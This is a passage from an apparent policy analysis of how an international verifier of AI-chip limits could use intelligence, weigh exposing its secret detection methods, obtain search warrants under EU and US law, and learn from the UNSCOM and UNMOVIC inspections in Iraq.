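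None of the 14 is among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether the United States would share intelligence about a Chinese site, or China about an American one, with a verifier that both countries help to govern.

Confidentiality can also weaken the verifier's legitimacy. States choose what intelligence to submit, and they will mostly submit files about rivals, so even a scrupulous verifier will struggle to look impartial. Member states may also stop understanding how the system works. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to member states. Acton (2014) accepts in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies and the verifiers, but considers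 it critical to effective verification. That seems right for hidden chip clusters, since a verifier would have few ways to find them without intelligence from states.

### When a case is worth the method

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, asked when a government should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that the rival may notice and close it. A verifier with a secret detection method faces the same choice. Using the method in a trial may expose it, but if the verifier saves it for a bigger case, someone may leak it first.

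Suppose one case arrives each year. The verifier knows the stakes of the current case and how common large and small cases are, but not when the next large one will come. It sets a threshold and uses the method only in cases whose stakes reach it. The model has these quantities:

- p is the chance that a case reaches the threshold, and g is the average stakes of the cases that do.
- S is the chance that the method is still secret a year later if the verifier uses it, and P is the chance if it does not.
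- w is the discount factor, which makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now.
- V is the total value of having the method.

With chance p, the verifier gains g now and still has the method next year with chance S. Otherwise it gains nothing now and still has the method with chance P. So

V = p(g + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

and collecting the V terms gives

V = p·g / (1 − w[p·S + (1 − p)·P])

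Axelrod and Iliev call S "stealth" and P "persistence", and define them as the chances that the resource still works, which differ slightly from the chances that it stays secret. Some detection methods work even when every owner knows about them, so their S is close to 1 whatever a court reveals.

As an example, suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, w is 0.9 and P is 0.95. Suppose also that the method has an even chance of staying secret after an open trial, so S is 0.5. With a threshold of 5, six cases in ten qualify and their average stakes are 7.5, so p·g is 4.5. The expression in square brackets is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.68. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.388, and dividing 4.5 by this gives a V of about 11.6. Thresholds of 4 and 6 give about 11.4 and 11.5, and the other thresholds give lower values.

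If the court lets the prosecutor keep most of the method secret, S might rise to 0.9. The best threshold is then 2, and V is about 29.1. The table also includes an intermediate case.

| S, chance the method survives a use | Best threshold | Share of cases in which to use it | V | Average uses over the method's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 70% | 16.2 | 3.1 |
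| 0.9 | 2 | 90% | 29.1 | 9.5 |

Protecting a method in court therefore makes it usable in a larger share of cases, including fairly small ones. The method also lasts longer, so its total number of uses grows even more than that share.

Using the method lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, so the verifier loses w(P − S)V on average with each use. The verifier should use the method whenever the stakes exceed this loss, which puts the threshold at about 4.7 when S is 0.5 and about 1.3 when S is 0.9. A prosecutor who will never need the method again bears none of the loss and would want to use it in every case. The two can therefore disagree even if both are honest and well informed, which helps explain why suppliers of intelligence insist on originator control.

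Protection might make convictions harder to win, since a judge or jury may distrust evidence that nobody can examine properly. V is proportional to the gain from each case, so if protection halved that gain, V would still be about 14.6, more than the 11.6 for an open trial. But V measures only the verifier's gain, so it leaves out the harm to a defendant who cannot contest the thermal image.

A verifier that can't keep its detection methods secret should use them sooner, because it gains little by holding cases back to protect those methods. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, where a die roll sets the stakes, a resource with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year is best used immediately, however low the roll. Similarly, if P in the AI example fell to 0.6 while S stayed at 0.5, the best threshold would be 1.

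Rare, very large stakes have the opposite effect. AI cases are probably like this, since a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips matters far more than one of 30. If the ten possible stakes doubled at each step from 1 to 512, the verifier should use the method only for the two largest when S is 0.5, and for the five largest when S is 0.9. Small smugglers would then rarely face the verifier's best evidence, so the police would have to catch them by other means, such as stings, which reveal nothing about the verifier's methods.

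Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four past cases. The closest to a verifier's problem is China's cut in rare-earth exports in September 2010, when Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days of the cut. Importing countries then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had used up a powerful threat on a minor dispute. A verifier would make the same mistake if it revealed its best method to convict a broker who had only 30 chips. But China's rare-earth controls put pressure on foreign manufacturers again in 2025, so the importers seem to have adapted less than Axelrod and Iliev supposed. A verifier will struggle to estimate S for a secret method if experts can misjudge it this badly for a public event.

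For software, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years, which implies a P close to 1. A verifier would have no such record, but it could run the calculation with several values of S and P and see whether the decision changes. In the illustrative case, a charge with stakes of 8 is worth bringing at every value of S in the table, while one with stakes of 3 is worth bringing only at the highest value.

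### How many tip-offs deterrence can survive

Axelrod and Iliev's model treats violations as events that nobody chooses, whereas in an inspection game the warehouse owner also makes a choice. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. The inspector looks for a scheme that makes obeying the better choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field back to arms control problems in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

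A very simple version shows how tip-offs affect an owner's decision to cheat. Let b be the owner's gain from cheating, d the chance that the verifier detects it and the police raid the site, and F the penalty. Without tip-offs, cheating is worthwhile only if b is greater than d × F. If, for illustration, b is 1, d is 0.5 and F is 4, the expected penalty is 2, twice the gain, so a calculating owner obeys.

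Let t be the chance that a warning reaches the owner in time to clear the building. The owner is penalized only if a raid comes without a timely warning, so the expected penalty falls to (1 − t) × d × F, or 2(1 − t). Cheating is worthwhile when this is less than 1, so when t is greater than one half. In general, deterrence fails when t is greater than 1 − b/(dF).

This assumes that an owner who is caught still keeps the gain. That is true of a forbidden training run if the owner sent the finished model elsewhere over the network before the raid, but not of a cluster that the police seize before it has done anything useful. If the owner also loses the gain when caught, the expected payoff from cheating is 1 − 2.5(1 − t), and deterrence holds until t reaches 0.6. So an early raid makes deterrence somewhat more robust to leaks.

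Higher penalties are a poor remedy for frequent tip-offs. In the version where the owner keeps the gain, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times that gain if nine raids in ten came with a warning. Few companies could pay such a fine. Better detection would not help enough either, since even a d of 1 would only raise the critical value of t from 0.5 to 0.75.

A fuller referral can raise both the chance of a raid (d) and the chance that the target is warned (t). Suppose a short referral gives d = 0.5 and t = 0.2, so the chance of a raid without warning is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A full file might persuade more judges and raise d to 0.8, but if it also passed through enough hands to raise t to 0.7, the chance of a raid without warning would fall to 0.24. That is below the 0.25 needed for deterrence in this example.

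Real inspectors also have limited resources, and the owner knows it. von Stengel (2014) generalises a classic game by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In a summary of a talk on such games, von Stengel says an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy in advance, but only while inspections remain. Under the MIRI draft's annual limit on visits, an owner who knew the verifier had used them all by October could cheat until January.

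### Publicity, disloyal officials and judges

An inspector who commits to a strategy deters people partly because they know about it. Axelrod and Iliev's model, however, gives the verifier a reason to keep its detection method secret. The verifier can partly achieve both deterrence and secrecy by publishing how many sites it inspects and how many violations it finds, without explaining how it chose the sites. But site owners may not believe the figures until they see someone convicted, and the conviction may reveal the method.

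The threshold model could include publicity as an addition to the stakes. Suppose that in the example with S at 0.5, each public trial deters other owners enough to add 3 points to the value of the case. The best threshold falls only from 5 to 4, because later trials would also bring the extra points, which makes the method more worth keeping. But Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a rule by showing how common cheating is, so a verifier might want to keep some cases quiet even when no method is at risk.

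Officials with divided loyalties are harder to include. If each person who knows about a planned raid has a 2 per cent chance of warning the owner, 35 people are enough to push t above one half. At 5 per cent, 14 are enough. A referral that goes through a ministry, a police unit, a prosecutor's office and a court could easily reach that many people. But this calculation assumes that officials act independently, which is false if the government is protecting the site. In that case, t is close to 1 even if very few people know, and no realistic penalty would deter the owner. An average t from ordinary smuggling cases would badly understate this risk.

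A disloyal official can also reveal the method without mentioning any particular raid. The verifier might not notice for years, and in the meantime it would keep setting its threshold as if the method were secret and treat the lack of heat from a warehouse as evidence that there were no chips inside.

In the threshold model, the verifier knows S when it decides whether to use the method. In a real prosecution, a judge decides how much the prosecution must disclose, often after charges are filed, and a prosecutor ordered to disclose the method may drop the case to protect it. Suppose judges protect the method in half of all cases (S = 0.9) and expose it in the other half (S = 0.5). If the ruling comes only after the verifier has committed, the verifier has to plan for the average S of 0.7, and V is 16.2. If a judge could rule before charges were filed, the verifier could support every protected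 case and support unprotected cases only when the stakes were 8 or more, which would raise V to about 18. An early ruling would also spare some defendants a prosecution that later collapses.

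## What courts and statutes require before inspectors enter

When the owner of a suspected warehouse refuses to open the door, the police usually need a judge's permission to force it, and the judge will want to know why the verifier suspects the owner. European competition law has dealt with this problem for decades. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or share out a market. Its officials search company offices across the EU, but must rely on national police if a company refuses to let them in.

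### How a Commission inspection works

Under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009), the Commission adopts an inspection decision that states the subject and purpose of the search, its starting date, the penalties for refusing, and the company's right to challenge the decision in the EU's own court. The Commission must first consult the competition authority of the state concerned, so some national officials know about the search in advance.

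European Commission officials may enter business premises, read and copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. Officials from the national authority can help them and have the same powers, according to the Commission's *Inspections explanatory note* (2021). A company that refuses entry risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse. For a cloud company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be up to €100 million, plus up to about €1.4 million a day. These fines would do little to deter a shell company that exists only to rent a warehouse, because it has almost no turnover.

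If the company still refuses, the member state must give the inspectors the help they need, including police. If national law requires a judge to approve the use of force, someone must apply for that approval, and can do so in advance as a precaution. The judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask for detailed explanations, but cannot demand the Commission's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's court can rule whether the decision is lawful. The Commission always needs a national judge's approval before it searches a private home.

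The listed powers cover copying records but not taking equipment away. An AI verifier with the same powers could photograph serial numbers, but the police would need a separate basis in national law to seize the chips.

EU lawmakers have since given national judges almost word for word the same test in the law on the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Springlex's *Article 20 Authorisation by a judicial authority* (2024) reproduces the text, which the drafters of an AI agreement could copy, at least for states with similar courts.

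### What the judge may ask, and what the Commission may keep back

The German chemicals company Hoechst turned European Commission inspectors away in January 1987. A Frankfurt court at first refused a search warrant because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion against the company, and the inspectors did not get in until April. The dispute led to the *Hoechst* judgment of 1989, whose main points the European Court of Justice restated in *Roquette Freres* (2002). Inspectors acting alone may ask a company to show them any document or open any cupboard. Only national authorities may force their way in or search without the management's permission, and they must follow national safeguards. The national judge can stop force that is arbitrary or excessive, but can't overrule the Commission on whether an inspection is needed.

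*Hoechst* left open how much the judge had to be told, and the Roquette case answered that. In September 1998 the Commission suspected Roquette Frères, a maker of sodium gluconate, of belonging to a cartel, and French officials asked the president of the regional court in Lille for permission to search in case the company resisted. They attached little more than the Commission's decision and a copy of the *Hoechst* judgment. The judge approved the search the same day. Roquette let the inspectors in but appealed, arguing that the judge had been shown no grounds for suspicion.

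The court ruled that the Commission must give the national judge:

- the essential features of the suspected infringement, including at least the market and the kind of restriction
- an account of how the company is thought to be involved
- detailed explanations showing that the Commission has solid information and evidence
- a description, as precise as possible, of what the inspectors are looking for and what powers they have
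- if the request is a precaution, the reasons why the facts would otherwise be impossible or very difficult to establish.

The Commission can keep the evidence itself in Brussels. The court accepted that national procedures might expose an informant if the Commission had to send its file to each country. Sending files could also delay simultaneous searches in several states. The Commission had not told the Lille judge whether its evidence was a complaint, testimony or documents, but the court thought the Commission's description of the cartel's secret meetings was detailed enough to show that it had evidence. However, anyone who attended those meetings may be able to guess the informant's identity from such a detailed description.

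A judge who finds the Commission's explanations inadequate must quickly ask for more before refusing, and the Commission may answer orally. The judge may refuse if no adequate answer comes, or if the suspected offence is so minor, or the evidence sought so peripheral, that a forced search would be plainly disproportionate. The court also warned national judges that referring a legal question to Luxembourg before a search could delay the search and make it public.

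Carnegie and Carson recommend roughly this arrangement for intelligence, with a trusted body checking the details and passing on only its conclusions. But the Lille judge could rely on the Commission's summary partly because a higher court could later examine the evidence behind it. If that court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission can't use the documents collected in the inspection. Without such a court, a national judge would have to trust an AI verifier's account of what was in its file.

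### Two inspections that went wrong

In March 2011 the Commission searched Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over claims that its energy subsidiary gave other parts of the group unjustified preferential treatment. On the second day it adopted another inspection decision, about suspected discrimination by a different subsidiary, DUSS, and in July it inspected the company a third time, also over DUSS (Noerr, *Dawn raids*). But officials had told the inspectors about the DUSS complaint just before the first search began.

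The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission's briefing to its inspectors went beyond general background because it concerned a separate complaint, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids*. After the briefing, the inspectors had taken documents that fell outside the first decision. The court found the first inspection irregular and set aside the second and third decisions, according to the Italian law journal Eurojus. Inspectors who find signs of another offence by chance may still use them to start a new investigation, but here the Commission had told them what else to look for without a decision that covered it.

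A verifier could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its inspectors are about to visit a data centre to count undeclared chips, and an intelligence service reports that the owner is also running a forbidden training job there. The verifier would naturally want to tell the inspectors, but the *Deutsche Bahn* rule would first require it to add the second suspicion to the decision before the visit or adopt a separate one, and either would reveal the suspicion to the owner. Not telling the inspectors would keep the suspicion secret, but they might then miss the evidence.

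The second failure was in how the Commission handled informants. In February 2017 it ordered inspections of several French retail companies, including the supermarket groups Intermarché and Casino, which it suspected of exchanging information. It had interviewed their suppliers beforehand without recording the interviews. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the inspection decisions (*The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court*, 2023). The Commission must record any interview it holds to collect information about the subject of an investigation, even if it has not yet formally opened one. The unrecorded interviews were the main support for the decisions, so without them the Commission lacked sufficiently serious grounds for the searches.

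The recording rule can deter nervous witnesses. An engineer who wants to report a hidden cluster might agree to talk privately but refuse to have the conversation put on record, and a voice recording is probably the most damaging thing a verifier could leak. The Commission may choose the form of the recording, so a verifier could perhaps use signed notes and store the engineer's name separately. It could also use the conversation only as a lead to other evidence, such as electricity data, and base the inspection on that evidence. The court annulled the Commission's decision because the unrecorded interviews were essential to it, so a decision with enough independent support might have survived.

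The companies waited six years for the ruling. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, which represented Intermarché, the Commission then closed the investigation without finding any infringement.

### American warrants for chemical weapons inspectors

A 1998 US law, now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into private factories. The US National Authority, a government office, must authorise every visit. An FBI special agent accompanies every inspection team, except at plants where the United States destroys its own chemical weapons. The provision on the FBI gives the agent no particular task. It bars employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from coming along, presumably so that owners need not fear that an arms control visit will lead to a pollution case. The *Deutsche Bahn* ruling protects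 companies from a similar surprise, but the FBI agent's presence may still worry owners who fear criminal charges.

Under the U.S. Code, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough, and the judge must promptly issue it if the government shows that the plant has to report its chemicals, that officials chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the inspection will stay within certain limits. The government does not have to suspect the owner of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime.

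| | EU competition inspection | US routine chemical inspection | US challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion needed to use force | Reasonable grounds | None | Probable cause |
| What the judge receives | Explanations, but not the evidence file | The basis for choosing the site | The accusing state's evidence or reasons, and any other proof |
| What the occupant learns beforehand | Usually nothing | Written notice, within six hours where possible | Written notice, with the accusing state's evidence or reasons |
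| Who accompanies the inspectors | National competition officials, and police if needed | An FBI agent | An FBI agent |

US law makes it easier for verifiers to enter a declared plant that nobody suspects than an undeclared plant under suspicion. This is reasonable, because a company that has to declare its chemicals has been told to expect inspectors, while a challenge inspection can follow an accusation against anyone. But it is awkward for verifiers, because the state with the best information may not want to show it to an American judge, and a vague accusation will not amount to probable cause.

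Notice also comes before the warrant. The National Authority decides when to notify the occupant of a challenge inspection, but the notice has to include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing state gave. The owner is absent from the warrant hearing but may already know what the judge is about to read. The word "appropriate" probably allows officials to leave out something like a satellite image. Even so, the law comes close to requiring a tip-off, which would be much less of a problem at a chemical plant, whose equipment leaves traces, than with a server that its owner can wipe in minutes.

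The US President may also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception, and other states could copy the American one to protect their own secret sites. Nobody knows how American judges would handle an accusation from a foreign government, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

### What inspectors may see inside

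A warrant lets inspectors into a building, but most of what is inside may be irrelevant to their inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access in challenge inspections, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present, and ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. If it keeps an object covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation.

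The treaty also requires the host to allow as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit, so the United States can still require a warrant. The host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the site's perimeter, which gives a court a few days to decide whether to issue one.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives nuclear inspectors access to more places than the older agreements did. A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of information useful for making weapons. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can usually ask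 to see any other building there at two hours' notice.

American law also provides for agreements covering particular plants, which list the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not see. The plant's owner can help prepare for the negotiations over these agreements. Unless the Convention requires otherwise, inspectors get no research, pricing or personnel data, but they can see shipment data. That division would suit investigations of smuggled chips quite well, because delivery records matter more there than the owner's research. American law also forbids sending chemical samples out of the country for analysis. If the same rule applied to chips and disk drives, the verifier could not use its own laboratory and would have to bring its equipment to the site or trust a local laboratory.

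Managed access suits a count of chips, because staff can log off and cover their screens while inspectors open cabinets and read serial numbers. Random selection also works reasonably well. Suppose a hall has 200 covered cabinets that the owner says contain ordinary storage, but ten of them hold AI chips. If inspectors choose 20 cabinets at random, they have about a 66 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten. With 40 cabinets, the chance is about 90 per cent. Knowing the method beforehand doesn't help the owner hide the chips, because the selection follows no pattern.

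It is much less suited to a forbidden training run, because the evidence is on the computers the staff have just logged off. Harack's method of running agreed code on private data could partly solve this problem if the owner cooperates. Otherwise someone has to read the logs, and that person will also see a lot of other information.

### An application to search the warehouse

Suppose the verifier wants to enter the undeclared warehouse that draws four megawatts day and night. Under the *Roquette* rules, it would name in its application the suspected breach (possession of undeclared chips above the legal limit) and the company that rents the building and pays for the electricity. It would state that it holds heat and power measurements that do not fit a cold store, without attaching the thermal image. It would ask for access to the server racks, serial numbers and delivery papers, and would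 explain that the owner could wipe the disks if warned.

An American judge hearing a request for a challenge inspection would probably need more than an unusual power bill to find probable cause, because a cryptocurrency mine could have the same bill. The government might need a supplier's records showing that AI chips went to the address, or a statement from an employee. The law would also have to make possessing undeclared chips a crime, or there would be no crime for which to show probable cause.

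The Lille judge authorised the inspection in less than a day, and the inspectors arrived six days after the Commission's decision. Hoechst kept the inspectors out for more than two months. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the Lille judge was quick partly because the application contained very little. But they suggest that getting approval in advance is the best way to meet a deadline like the 24-hour one in the MIRI draft.

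In a case like Roquette's, the people who know about a search beforehand include the Commission's team, the national competition authority, the officials who write the application, the judge and probably a clerk. French law at the time also had the judge appoint one or more senior police officers to assist. The company's lawyers learned of the search only on the day it began, when officials served the order. The court therefore adds only some of the people who know. If each person has an illustrative 2 per cent chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is about 15 per cent with eight people, and adding a judge, a clerk and two police officers raises it to about 22 per cent. The police officers would have to learn of the search eventually anyway.

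### Whether the judge is worth the risk

Opponents of requiring a judge's approval have two reasonable concerns. Anyone who reads the application can leak it, and a judge who demands detailed evidence can force the verifier to either reveal its methods or give up the search. The European rulings support the concern about revealing methods more than the concern about tip-offs. In *Roquette*, the court relied on the risk that information might leak, and did not cite any search that a courtroom leak had ruined.

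The judge also provides legal authority for the entry, which the verifier can't supply itself. Police officers who break down a door on a foreign body's word may be breaking the law, and a court may later exclude what they find. The occupant needs protection too, because the verifier will sometimes be wrong. Officials copied the contents of the French retailers' computers based on conversations that nobody could check.

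It is unclear how much protection a judge provides when the evidence is held elsewhere. *Multi level administration inspections and fundamental rights* argues that the remedies available after an EU inspection fall short of what the European Court of Human Rights requires. White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* reports that the Court of Justice rejected a similar objection from Casino and Intermarché. The companies won on other grounds, which shows that the remedy can work, but the case took six years and a smaller firm might not have lasted that long. A delayed remedy is also less useful against an AI verifier, because a court can order the verifier to return documents but cannot erase what its member states have learned about a data centre's location and number of chips.

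The *Roquette* compromise looks good on balance for a privately owned warehouse. One judge hears the request without the owner present and learns what the verifier suspects and why it is confident, but does not see the sources. The American procedure notifies the occupant first, which reveals much more and would need to change for evidence that someone can delete.

All of these rules developed in states with independent courts, where a judge can refuse the government and expect it to obey. In China, courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A Chinese judge could authorise a search for a smuggler's chips, but would be unlikely to send police into a site that the party wanted to protect. In the United States, the President could refuse the inspection before a judge heard about it. States could set up a small panel of judges from several countries, attached to the verifier, who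 would see the whole file and approve each inspection. The host state's police would still need a domestic law requiring them to obey the panel.

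## What happened when weapons inspectors worked with intelligence services and police

A judge can let inspectors into a building, but the inspectors first need to know which building to ask for. In Iraq in the 1990s, foreign intelligence services often told them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA do the same for its nuclear programme. UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice because Iraq had lost a war. An AI verifier is unlikely to get such powers, but whenever a state hid its own chips, the verifier would share UNSCOM's main difficulty of needing access from the government it suspected.

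### Why UNSCOM needed other people's secrets

Iraq had to declare its forbidden weapons and related sites, but its first declarations were incomplete and misleading. According to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence about sites that Iraq had left out. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, writes that a few states also supplied satellite photographs, reports from defectors, and lists of signs that might reveal illicit work.

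In one case, American analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects that they could not identify. In June 1991, a human source helped a team of IAEA inspectors understand that the objects were electromagnets for enriching uranium by a method most experts had nearly forgotten.

Inspectors could also find a lot without secret intelligence. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made a pesticide and animal feed, but inspectors noticed that the plant's drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size to lodge in human lungs. Iraq also claimed that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. UNSCOM saw that the list had senior officials and technicians but nobody in between, and eventually identified more than 150 people. An inspector could explain either finding in open court without exposing a source.

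By 1996, according to Tucker, UNSCOM's own analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections. So UNSCOM depended on national intelligence most at the start, before it had its own files. An AI verifier would probably also depend on national intelligence most in its first years, which is awkward because it would not yet have a record of impartiality.

### What governments got in return

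In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, which later published a frank account of both bodies' successes and failures, *Observations and Lessons Learned*. According to this account, governments seconded and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff. Inspectors typically served for a few weeks and then returned to their jobs, some of them in national defence laboratories. UNSCOM told them to take no instructions from any government, but they still went home knowing what they had seen in places such as Iraqi missile factories.

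The surveillance flights gave Washington information more directly. The sharpness of American satellite photographs was secret, so only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could look at them, and UNSCOM's analysts could not keep copies. As a substitute, the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. Tucker writes that before each flight UNSCOM told the American government which places it wanted to photograph. UNSCOM kept the film, but it arrived developed, so Americans had presumably handled it first. Even if they never looked at it, they knew from the flight requests which places interested the inspectors.

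UNSCOM also encrypted some of its messages between Baghdad and New York with a system that one member state had helped to provide. UNMOVIC explains that the priority was to stop Iraq from reading the messages, and that protection against countries with the best codebreakers was "not so essential". That was a reasonable choice when those countries were UNSCOM's main supporters, but it would be a poor one for an AI verifier that had to inspect them.

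### The air strikes of December 1998

On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The next day UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Over the following months, the American press published several accusations about UNSCOM's links with intelligence services. The evidence for these accusations varies widely.

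UNSCOM listened to Iraqi communications with American help. Scott Ritter, an American who ran inspections until he resigned in August 1998, described the operation publicly, and American officials defended it as a way to find weapons that Iraq was moving around. But the guards and security services that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening to them to find weapons would also learn about his security. Ritter also alleged that the United States later took over the operation and gave UNSCOM only part of what it heard.

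In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe*, citing mostly anonymous sources, reported that the United States had used information collected through UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone, and the State Department denied that the purpose had been to weaken the regime. In March the *Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's video monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. If that is true, Butler could have been wrong without knowing it.

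The evidence for the accusation about the air strikes is weaker. In the *Post* in January 1999, military analyst William Arkin went through the target list and classified about half of the roughly 100 targets as part of Saddam's own apparatus, such as palaces, guard units and secret police. He argued that UNSCOM's work had shown the planners where to aim. This is plausible, and he had spoken to officers who knew about the planning. But the American military also had satellites and informants, and there seems to be no public document that traces a particular target to a particular UNSCOM file.

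UNSCOM's standing suffered anyway. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were more interested in intelligence than in disarmament, and had at one point barred Americans from the teams. UNMOVIC refers to a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American influence. UNSCOM's inspectors never went back, and Iraq had no UN weapons inspections for almost four years, apart from limited IAEA visits to declared nuclear material. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq resumed forbidden missile work during those years. Leaks don't explain all of the gap in inspections, because the air strikes and a divided Security Council also had a lot to do with it.

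A government with a secret data centre would have similar reasons for suspicion. Someone planning an air strike would want the site's coordinates and details of its power lines and cooling plant, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow such strikes.

### Keeping a surprise inspection secret

UNSCOM planned its inspections in New York and assembled its teams in Bahrain, but once the teams reached Baghdad, Iraqi escorts went with them on every visit and filmed it. The chief inspector's first duties included meeting Iraqi officials and explaining the purpose of the mission. Teams took roundabout routes so that the escorts would not work out the destination until the last moment. Helicopter crews then hovered over the perimeter to see whether anyone was carrying equipment out, and inspectors usually told the workers to stay where they were.

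Inspectors used coded locks in their offices, occasionally swept the rooms for bugs, and sent the most sensitive papers by messenger. When UNSCOM left Baghdad in a hurry in autumn 1998, staff destroyed the computers' hard drives because many could not be removed. These precautions show what the inspectors feared, but not how often Iraq found out about a visit.

There is better evidence about UNMOVIC's inspections. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was trying to tap all of the inspectors' communications. He also showed satellite pictures of bunkers at Taji that were empty when the inspectors arrived, and suggested that someone had tipped Iraq off. Nine days later UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Council that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites without seeing convincing evidence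 that Iraq knew in advance that they were coming. He said the movements at Taji could just as easily have been routine.

After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, so Blix was probably right. Tip-offs are hard to measure because a site looks the same to inspectors whether the owner cleared it after a warning or never had anything to hide. A government that is sure of the owner's guilt will tend to assume there was a warning. An AI verifier that found an empty warehouse would have the same problem, although monitoring the building's power use beforehand would help.

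Secrecy also made the inspectors less efficient. UNSCOM's chemical, biological and missile teams kept their plans from one another, and sometimes two teams arrived at the same site at the same time. Other times, a team reached what it thought was a new site and found that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC put all planning in one division, but thought its time in Iraq was too short to tell how well this worked. If an AI verifier and a national police force kept their plans from each other, their visits could overlap in the same way, possibly during an undercover police operation.

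Iraq also learned from the inspections themselves. Tucker writes that Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and adjusted their declarations to match, in effect telling the UN what it already knew. An AI verifier also reveals what it knows when it asks a very precise question. If it asks about 40 servers in the north hall, the owner learns that the verifier has a source and that it may not know about the south hall.

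### What the one-way rule cost

Blix, a Swedish diplomat, had previously led the IAEA. Under him, UNMOVIC's staff were mostly UN employees on contracts, and it trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. It bought commercial satellite pictures, which by 2003 could show objects about 60 centimetres across, but it still accepted American and French surveillance flights. It also kept around a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, so it did not break completely with UNSCOM.

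Governments could give intelligence to Blix or to one designated office, but UNMOVIC would not share intelligence with them or collect it for them. It could still ask them to clarify something or tell them what kind of information would be useful, and an attentive intelligence officer could learn a little from those requests.

UNMOVIC admits that the rule went against the normal practice of intelligence services, which expect something in return, and "may have discouraged" some governments from sharing. It cannot tell how much they withheld, or whether the rule or fear of leaks was the reason. Private companies also withheld information, but the rule is unlikely to explain that, because suppliers of equipment such as industrial driers don't expect intelligence in return for their invoices.

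Blix said later that inspectors found anything at all in only three of the cases they followed up on intelligence, and that none of these involved weapons of mass destruction. The tips were poor mostly because the intelligence was wrong, rather than because the agencies had kept their best information for themselves. The American search teams that followed the invasion had access to American intelligence and could go where they liked, and they found no stockpiles either. The rule therefore probably did little harm in this case, though it might have done much more in a country that really did have hidden weapons.

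The rule also means that a supplier may never learn whether its source was right, and may keep trusting a bad one. This mattered less in Iraq because Blix reported publicly to the Council, so any government could see that the inspectors were finding very little. An AI verifier could tell a supplier whether it had found undeclared chips, without describing the site. Even that answer would be valuable to a supplier that was the host's main rival, so the verifier should probably not share it until the whole council has the result.

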